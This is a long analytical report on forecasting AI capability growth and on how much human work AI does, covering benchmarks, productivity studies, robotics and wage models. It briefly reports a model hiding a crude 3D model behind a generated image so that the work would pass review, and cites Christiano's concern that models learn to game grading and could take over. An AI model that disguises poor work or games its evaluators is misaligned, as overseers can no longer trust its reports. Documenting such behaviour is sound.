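A test can't show how capable a model is if the model passes all of it. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded METR's test set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and from May METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

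Suppose all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours, and the odds of success followed the formula above with *β* = 1. A model with a 50-hour horizon would solve about 29, and a model with a 500-hour horizon would solve all 31. A tenfold difference in measured horizon would then depend on two tasks, and a flaw in either could create or hide it.

Harder tasks are expensive to use for measurement because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold a year, so a year later the same design would need 320-hour tasks and 32,000 hours of work. Each task would also take a person eight weeks, during which the horizon would grow another 40%. If growth continues,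 direct measurement will probably become impractical before growth stops.

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no coordination with other people, penalize mistakes only mildly and must have answers that a program can score. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that those people were too similar to each other.

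Using company data on real tasks, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that extrapolating from capability scores gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, and that the gap is widening.

The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October 2026 partly support him. Fitting METR's formula to the two task lengths OpenAI reported (two to four hours and four to eight) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are far below 27 hours, and they doubled about every five months instead of every 3.6. That is still rapid exponential growth, but the estimate relies on only two task lengths per month, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

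### Which curve fits best

In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability: its capability index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and the programming test WeirdML V2. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the test.

On the first three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the comparison could not determine the growth rate. The test used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means that time horizons in hours grew exponentially.

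None of the eight curves Epoch AI compared had a ceiling, so the comparison cannot show that a plateau is unlikely, though it is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024. METR deliberately leaves out S-curves, partly because it has seen no slowdown. When all the data come from before the curve starts to flatten, small changes in the data also produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

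*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve passed its midpoint, where it is at half its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling below about 4.6 hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. Eleven days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, and after correcting an error in March it put that model's horizon at about 12 hours.

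The curve had seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But the researchers measured error in units of time, which gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, and offered their curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

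Their second model multiplies an AI model's basic ability by its reasoning ability and gives each its own S-curve. Basic ability passed its midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The product matched METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November results show no levelling off, so the forecast has failed so far. Its structure may still be right, since the researchers warned that a new breakthrough would extend the growth. They also proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last midpoint has passed. A smooth trend can therefore include several drivers that have already stalled.

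Equal steps on a capability index may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI has this problem, so a chart cannot show whether progress is "exponential" or "hitting the wall". Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every 5 points on Epoch AI's index, by a rule of thumb that Naam cites. The same progress is therefore a straight line on the index and an exponential on the horizon. But the horizon is measured in hours of human work, which have practical meaning, so whether it will reach a month is a definite question even if "ability" has no true scale.

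### What a compute slowdown would do

Another approach is to forecast the inputs and work out what they imply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. Under these assumptions, and because the horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

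They tested one consequence on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over a 10,000-fold range, though it flattened slightly at the top. They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implied. Delays are longest for the hardest milestones, because models reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

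The forecast's dates are outdated because AI has progressed faster than it assumed. The forecast started with the length of tasks AI can complete, its time horizon, doubling every seven months. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, and OpenAI's compute had grown at almost the same rate. Horizons now grow tenfold a year. If they still grew in proportion to compute, compute would also have to be growing about tenfold a year, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's is growing nearly that fast. Something else has sped up progress, perhaps reinforcement learning or AI's own contribution to research, which the model excludes.

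A one-month horizon (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. It would arrive in about September 2027 at the present pace, or in mid-2028 if growth slowed to half that rate tomorrow. A slowdown in compute would have to come very soon to delay this milestone by years, but a later one could still delay horizons of a year or a decade.

### The record of predicted stops

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. The doubling slowed to about every two years, but the trend held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, while engineers repeatedly forecast its end. Until about 2005, smaller transistors could also switch faster without using more power per area of chip. When this stopped, processor speeds levelled off at a few billion cycles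 a second. Chipmakers instead put several processors on each chip, and graphics chips, which have thousands of small processors, took over the work that could run in parallel. Neural networks can be trained in parallel, so the stall in speed helped push the industry towards the chips that AI now runs on.

Between 2012 and 2018, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 3.4 months. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that money, chip supply and engineering difficulty would end that trend, and that the next decade of progress could not rely on compute alone. They were right that the trend would end. Compute had been growing 11.5-fold a year, which would have multiplied it about 200,000-fold in five years. Since 2020 it has grown fivefold a year, or about 3,000-fold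 over five years. Progress continued because fivefold annual growth was still large, and better methods made up for much of the difference.

Two months later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He expected larger networks to remain unreliable and to lack real understanding, and wanted researchers to combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. No driver of growth had stalled at the time. In the same month, researchers published the correction that became the 20-token rule, and GPT-4 followed a year later. Marcus had a point about reliability, which still limits what work employers can hand over to AI. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 also use the kind of hybrid he recommended, in which a rule-based program checks what the network produces.

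The late-2024 reports of a plateau were the most accurate about the mechanism. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less than expected and that rivals had similar trouble. Pretraining had slowed, as OpenAI's loss figures later confirmed. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept progress going through 2025. Pretraining then sped up again in 2026.

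Some warnings came true in full. In 1984 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank warned that enthusiasm for AI was out of control and that an "AI winter" would follow. The leading products were expert systems, which followed rules dictated by specialists. They were costly to maintain and failed on cases their makers had not foreseen. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed, and funding fell. No equally promising method replaced hand-written rules until 2012, when neural networks trained on graphics chips became popular.

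The forecasts about compute and pretraining correctly identified a driver of progress that was slowing, but their pessimistic readers wrongly assumed that overall progress would slow with it. That assumption held in the 1980s because the field had no other method ready, whereas in late 2024 a replacement had already been on sale for two months. So when a driver stalls, it helps to ask whether a replacement already exists.

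In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of all compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not come yet.

### "Every exponential has ended"

Sceptics reply that growth always levels off, and that a long run of failed predictions of its end shows only that the end has not come yet. Compute will level off too, since it cannot keep multiplying at today's rate for even a century. Growth can also stop long before it reaches a physical limit. Airliners became many times faster between the 1920s and the 1960s, but have flown at about 900 kilometres an hour ever since. Faster airliners were possible, as Concorde showed, but they burned so much fuel that most passengers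 could not afford the fares.

We can't tell from this argument when growth will stop. Anyone who had predicted every year that Moore's law was about to end would have been wrong for half a century. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a neutral way to estimate the chance that a trend will continue. If the present is a random moment in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least another *t* years.

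Time horizons have grown exponentially for nearly eight years, since 2019. Gott's rule, which estimates how long a trend will last from its age alone, gives an 80% chance that this growth will continue for at least two more years. The faster pace dates only from about April 2024, so its chance of lasting another two years is lower, at 57%. Two more years at that pace would multiply horizons about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to some 2,700, or well over a year of full-time work.

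Specific evidence about a trend should change these odds. Money and chip supply seem able to support the growth of compute until about 2028 or 2029, which is a reason to put the odds of continued growth higher than the rule gives for the next two years and lower for the following five. The level at which growth stops also matters more than the fact that it stops. Airliner speeds levelled off far below what is physically possible, while chess programs are still improving long after they passed every human player.

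### Stops that people choose

Companies or governments could also stop growth on purpose. In November 2026 Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out what AI legislation should contain. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, it also described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

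At the current pace, a complete halt of six weeks would set progress back by about 0.4 of a doubling. The current training delay will probably set it back far less, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that models how AI might develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

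Longer pauses need more participants. If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, as ChinaTalk estimates, an American pause of more than about half a year would let them catch up unless they paused too. An agreement to pause would also need a quantity to limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether pretraining loss is a suitable one.

If training runs were limited, chips and ideas would still accumulate, as may have happened at OpenAI before its pretraining sped up in 2026. Progress could jump in the same way after a pause, so a plateau caused by a deliberate pause would be poor evidence that growth had stopped for good.

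Forecasts also influence people's choices. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart helped set off calls for a slowdown, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. It has also encouraged efforts to continue the growth, and The Indian Express describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of keeping the chart's line rising. Nobody can tell from the curve alone which reaction will be stronger.

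### What experts forecast

Forecasts one year ahead have done fairly well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's January 2026 forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, which had a median of 24 hours and 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, which made the forecast look far too low. In November the best public models were at 27 hours, close to the median, though this was measured on a new set of tasks.

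Longer forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different events.

| Who | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
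| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | AGI | Median of about three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | An AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| Paul Christiano | A disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of a government | "Reasonable chance" within six months |

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in April and May 2026. The forecast from superforecasters, people who have predicted events unusually well in past tournaments, is the most directly relevant to whether AI could take over human work. But it leaves out physical jobs and came before METR's and OpenAI's autumn results.

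Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave his three-year warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He worries that training teaches models to score well instead of helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He did not predict that AI will be able to do every job. A system skilled enough at hacking or biology to cause a catastrophe could still be a poor manager or teacher, so his warning and the 2050 median could both be right.

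Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports the six-month remark and Kokotajlo's date, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These people belong to a small community whose members influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Most of that community still expects extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Sceptics answer that the gains came with huge increases in money and compute that may not continue, that simulated tests exaggerate real usefulness, and that better AI researchers might not be enough to set off an intelligence explosion. OpenAI found only a small speed-up in its own models' progress, which supports the sceptics.

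The panel's date is also later because it covers every occupation. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outperform the best people in a typical occupation in 2032, with the dates for 500 occupations spread independently around that year in a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. The last of the 500 dates would then fall about three standard deviations later, in 2047. These numbers are invented, but a forecaster who gives a date in the 2040s for the last occupation may likewise expect AI to outperform the best people in half of them within six years.

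## How much human work AI does now

Forecasts of when AI will outperform people in every occupation extend into the 2040s, but employers already use it for some of their work. How much it does today depends on whether one counts tasks, jobs or workers.

### Tasks, jobs and workers

A job consists of many tasks, and a machine can often do the best-known one but not the rest. Robots with cameras can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joints. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026).

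An employer can also replace a worker without automating any whole job. Suppose AI takes over a quarter of each analyst's work on a team of four. Three analysts could then do the rest, if the employer can rearrange it. But if clients order more analyses because each one now costs less, all four may stay.

Most estimates start from tasks, because a task is easier to judge than a job. Researchers take a list such as O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each of about 800 occupations, and rate whether AI could do each task. They weight the ratings by the time workers spend on each task and by the number of workers, and call the result exposure. Anthropic explains in a March 2026 report on the labour market that teachers are less exposed than people whose whole job is remote, because AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom.

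About half of US work is exposed to language models alone, according to El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026), and Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that adding robots raises the share to about 80%. Exposure measures what machines could do, often in favourable conditions, not what employers use them for. The March report's ratings of language models date from early 2023, according to BestHub's *Anthropic’s AI Labor Impact Report Reveals Surprising Employment Gaps*, so they probably understate what AI can do today. But a list of separate tasks leaves out much of the effort of fitting them together, which makes whole jobs look easier to automate than they are.

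### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval test, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's 1,320 tasks, based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

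According to Epoch AI, another expert scores each task by comparing a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In autumn 2025, experts rated work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines this result in detail.

The testing company Artificial Analysis now runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which rates models the way chess players are rated. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. By the usual formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are nearly tied. The ratings don't measure how often a model matches a professional.

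The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Its researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to remodel an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three reviewers decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as meeting the brief at least as well as the professional's. They agree 94.4% of the time.

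When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest scores, from about a year after the index's release, as 41.3% (99 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

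The most recent jump is the largest, since Fable 5.1 had managed only 43 projects. The pass mark may partly explain it. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models but still unprofessional, because the setting for the stone was crude. If many projects were that close to acceptable, a modest improvement would let a lot of them pass at once. The remaining 141 projects may then take longer.

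The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while freelancers were paid $633 on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project. That is less than the freelancers' average, but they were paid $200 or less for half of the projects.

### Why the same model can score high and low

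GPT-5.2 took both tests, and its results were far apart.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work |
| Time a professional needs | 7 hours on average | 29 hours on average, median 11.5 |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, videos, floor plans, audio, web apps |
| Standard | As good as a professional's work | As good as a professional's work |
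| GPT-5.2's score | 70.9% | 2.5% |

The RLI and GDPval apply nearly the same standard, so the gap must come from the kind of work. A language model can write a document more or less directly, but it has to operate professional software to produce a 3D model or an edited video. Among the projects that early agents failed on the RLI, reviewers found amateurish quality in 45.6%, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7% and faulty files in 17.6%. Format also matters within GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on tasks that called for plain text, but 45–48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025).

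Project length does not explain which RLI projects AI can complete. The Center for AI Safety sorted the projects by how long they had taken the freelancer and found that AI's success did not fall as they got longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which works for software but describes this mixture of work poorly.

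Both tests also leave out much of what makes work difficult. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and those whose success shows only after months, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession. Lee points out that in a workplace it is often unclear what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

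Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. That is a big improvement on an earlier attempt by one researcher, in which AI failed every task. But if a report meets 13 of 20 criteria, someone still has to find and fix the other seven problems, so the score doesn't show how much of the work is finished.

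Checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a person needs a fifth of the time a task would take without AI to check each result, and redoes every task the AI got wrong. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time, the person still spends 80% of the original time (20% on checking and 60% on redoing). This falls to 50% if the AI succeeds 70% of the time, and to 25% if it succeeds 95% of the time. Beyond that point, better models save little more time unless checking also gets faster.

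AI cannot yet do that checking reliably for projects like those in the RLI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid this with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch that.

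Rare failures matter most where a single mistake is expensive. If automating a payment saves $20, and one payment in a thousand goes wrong at a cost of $30,000, errors cost an average of $30 per payment. A system that is right 99.9% of the time would then lose money unless someone checks it. A test with 240 projects is too small to measure error rates that low.

### What field studies of productivity find

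Field studies compare people at work with and without AI. One of the largest, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to different teams at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Beginners gained the most, and experienced agents gained very little.

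In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

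METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and found that estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher would probably not have bothered, so the large speed-up adds little value.

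Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, close to when METR had measured a slowdown.

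Faster output can create work elsewhere. Meta has reportedly found that coding agents caused 40% more major technical and security incidents, and that its programmers spend 70% more time fixing urgent problems, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. A study that timed only the writing of code would not measure either effect.

### Physical work

About 46% of US working hours go to physical tasks, which a language model cannot do without a machine to control. Robots can already do 74% of that work, but mostly in places designed for them. The table applies the ratings in Anthropic's robot study, as El Español reports them, to all US working hours.

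| Where robots can do the work | Share of physical work | Share of all working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Streets and other unpredictable places, or partly organised ones such as warehouses | 24% | 11% |
| Only in spaces built around the robot, such as assembly lines | 50% | 23% |
| Nowhere yet | 26% | 12% |

The work robots can do outside purpose-built spaces is mostly driving vehicles and moving or packing goods in warehouses. Robots still can't do most nursing or general repair, because that work needs fine hand control or contact with people.

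Price limits the use of robots much more than ability does. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of tasks. A robot that packs goods by hand costs $45,400 a year, slightly less than the $49,000 a person costs. Robots that weld, clean or wash dishes cost about four to six times as much as people. Even if robots became 20% cheaper, they would be competitive for only 0.8% of working hours. One reason is that they mostly compete with low-paid workers. People in jobs highly exposed to robots earn an average of $22.88 an hour, compared with $52.97 for people in jobs that robots cannot do.

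Anthropic expects the competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10% if equipment prices keep falling 3% a year, which would make them about 70% lower by then. One Chinese maker's humanoid robots became 72% cheaper in two years, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of an article in *The Economist*. This doesn't mean the share will reach 10% in two years, because a maker's average price can fall when it starts selling smaller models, and the yearly cost of a robot also includes installation, maintenance and supervision. If hardware is a third of the total, a 72% cut in its price lowers the total by only 24%. Still, 40 years looks too long if other makers' prices fall even half as fast.

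Robotics has progressed more slowly than language AI, partly because it has less training data. The web contains trillions of words but few records of the forces and movements that a hand uses to fold a sheet. Companies now train general models for robots and adapt them to each task, but most demonstrations still show one task in one setting. Epoch AI considers the transfer of skills to new settings the main bottleneck, and warns against assuming that a robot can do this unless a demonstration shows it.

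Hardware is another cause. Robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people but can run for 20 hours a day, so each does the equivalent of two to nearly seven hours of human work daily, or about one shift at most. Safety also slows robots down, because a robot cannot undo dropping a patient the way a language model can discard a bad draft.

Each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do only about 2% of the physical work that was still beyond them. At that pace, halving the remainder would take 34 years. Recent results suggest faster progress. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes how language models can now steer robots directly. Researchers used to think these models were too slow and too poor at judging space and physical cause and effect, but Isola sees those limits starting to fade. On RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6%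 for Fable 5.1, though the test takes place in a simulator, not in real kitchens or on building sites.

### Employment, wages and productivity

Anthropic's March 2026 report found no systematic rise in unemployment in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026). We would expect such a rise if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. The report used a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what models could do with how people use Claude at work, and gives more weight to automated use. The most exposed workers tend to be older, more educated and better paid than average, the opposite of those exposed to robots.

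The report found that fewer people aged 22 to 25 are entering occupations exposed to AI. The effect is slower hiring rather than layoffs, and it can easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures. A graduate who cannot find a programming job may go back to university or take a job in another field, and is then not counted as an unemployed programmer.

The share of the drop due to AI is harder to determine. Comparing exposed occupations with others removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a general recession. But some causes other than AI affect exposed jobs more. Software companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT came out. Slower hiring of young people would be expected if AI were doing the simpler tasks that employers used to give beginners, but the data do not rule out the other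 explanations.

Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 US job cuts in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts equal about 1% of the usual total for six months. The count could be too high or too low. Companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway because of weak sales, and the count leaves out jobs that companies quietly leave unfilled.

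There is less evidence on wages. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI with their pay records up to 2024. They ruled out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than 1%, and workers who used AI reported saving about 3% of their time. The data predate capable agents, so they are better evidence of how slowly pay responds to a new tool than of AI's effects in 2026.

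At these rates, AI's effect is hard to see in national productivity figures. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used it productively, output per hour would rise by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year. US productivity growth averages about 2% a year and often swings by a point from one year to the next, so other causes could easily hide a gain of that size. GDP also leaves out the value consumers get from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates at $172 billion a year in the US.

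### Why use lags behind ability

Dario Amodei has said that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar work. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, expected AI to replace most professional work within 12 to 18 months, according to Fortune (2026). Employment figures so far show no change on that scale, even though the models have improved about as fast as the optimists expected.

One explanation is that new technologies spread slowly for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, and their share reached half only around 1920. Owners first swapped the steam engine for one big motor and gained little. They gained much more when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could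 stand wherever the work needed it. By this reasoning, a company that gives its staff a chatbot without reorganizing their work will also gain little.

Differences between countries also suggest that AI's ability is not the only limit on its use. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio and colleagues. Many people in those regions could use the same models, so the gap cannot be due to compute, data or algorithms.

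People who expect a short lag answer that AI spreads faster than electricity did because it needs no new buildings and can help install itself. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. The share of projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

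Both sides could be right about different obstacles. According to Fortune, Anthropic's researchers attribute the lag to legal restrictions, the limits of the models, missing software and the need for people to review the results, and expect it to be temporary. Better models overcome the limits of current ones. Agents can write much of the missing software, and an agent that operates a computer the way a person does may not need special software. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of that skill. The need for review should shrink as errors become rarer, but more slowly, because people first have to collect evidence that errors are rare.

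Better models do not remove legal restrictions. In many places a licensed engineer has to sign off the plans for a bridge, and a doctor has to prescribe most drugs. Whoever signs can be sued by an injured party or punished by a regulator. Even if an AI did all the calculations, the engineer's job would remain until legislators or insurers found another way to assign blame. The work needed before signing could shrink much sooner, though, and one engineer might then sign off what five used to design.

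## Whether human work could run out

Labour has been scarce, and therefore well paid, for only about two centuries. Before that, land was the scarce input, as Korinek (2024) describes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Populations grew until the land could feed no more people, and an extra worker added almost nothing to output. During industrialisation, machines multiplied much faster than people, and because the machines still needed workers, pay in rich countries rose about 20-fold. Korinek expects AGI to end this scarcity, since a factory that makes chips and robots would in effect be making workers. Ending it would also require robots that can do any physical job, which he thinks will probably take more than five years.

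### A rising threshold

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model all work as tasks far smaller than those in job databases. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank the tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the compute a machine needs to do each one. By this ranking, walking over rough ground is much harder than adding up a spreadsheet. In the model, people can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises exponentially as computing improves.

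The outcome then depends on how human tasks are distributed by complexity. If there is no limit to how complex they can be, some will always remain above the threshold. If there is a limit, the threshold eventually passes it and machines can do every task.

Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable because the tasks complement each other. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. People earn more than machines as long as the capital available for each automated task exceeds the labour available for each human one. With ten units of capital per worker, people lose that advantage when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

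More capital postpones that point, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow 18% a year in the long run. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by up to 9% a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but more slowly than output. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and people lose their advantage, even though some tasks always remain for them.

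*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that, in today's economy, more automation would still raise average wages while reducing labour's share of income. Wages could drop in some sectors, though.

### The same threshold with and without a ceiling

The two cases become very different in a toy example where the threshold doubles every year and machines can already do half of all tasks. Capital starts at two units per worker and grows 10% a year. With a long tail, each doubling lets machines do 5% of the remaining human tasks. With a ceiling, each doubling adds 2.5% of all tasks, so machines can do everything after 20 years.

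Let *m* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *h* the share left to people and *K* the capital per worker. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output per worker is 1 / (*m*²/*K* + *h*²) and the wage is (*h* × output)². Once people lose their advantage, some of them work alongside machines on automated tasks, and the wage stays at 1, the amount a worker could produce without machines. The table scales wages so that the starting wage, 1.78, equals 100.

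| Year | Threshold | Tasks left to people, long tail | Wage, long tail | Tasks left to people, ceiling | Wage, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 39% | 119 | 38% | 115 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30% | 148 | 25% | 120 |
| 15 | 33,000 | 23% | 195 | 13% | 76 |
| 20 | 1 million | 18% | 267 | 0% | 56 |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 6% | 1,219 | 0% | 56 |

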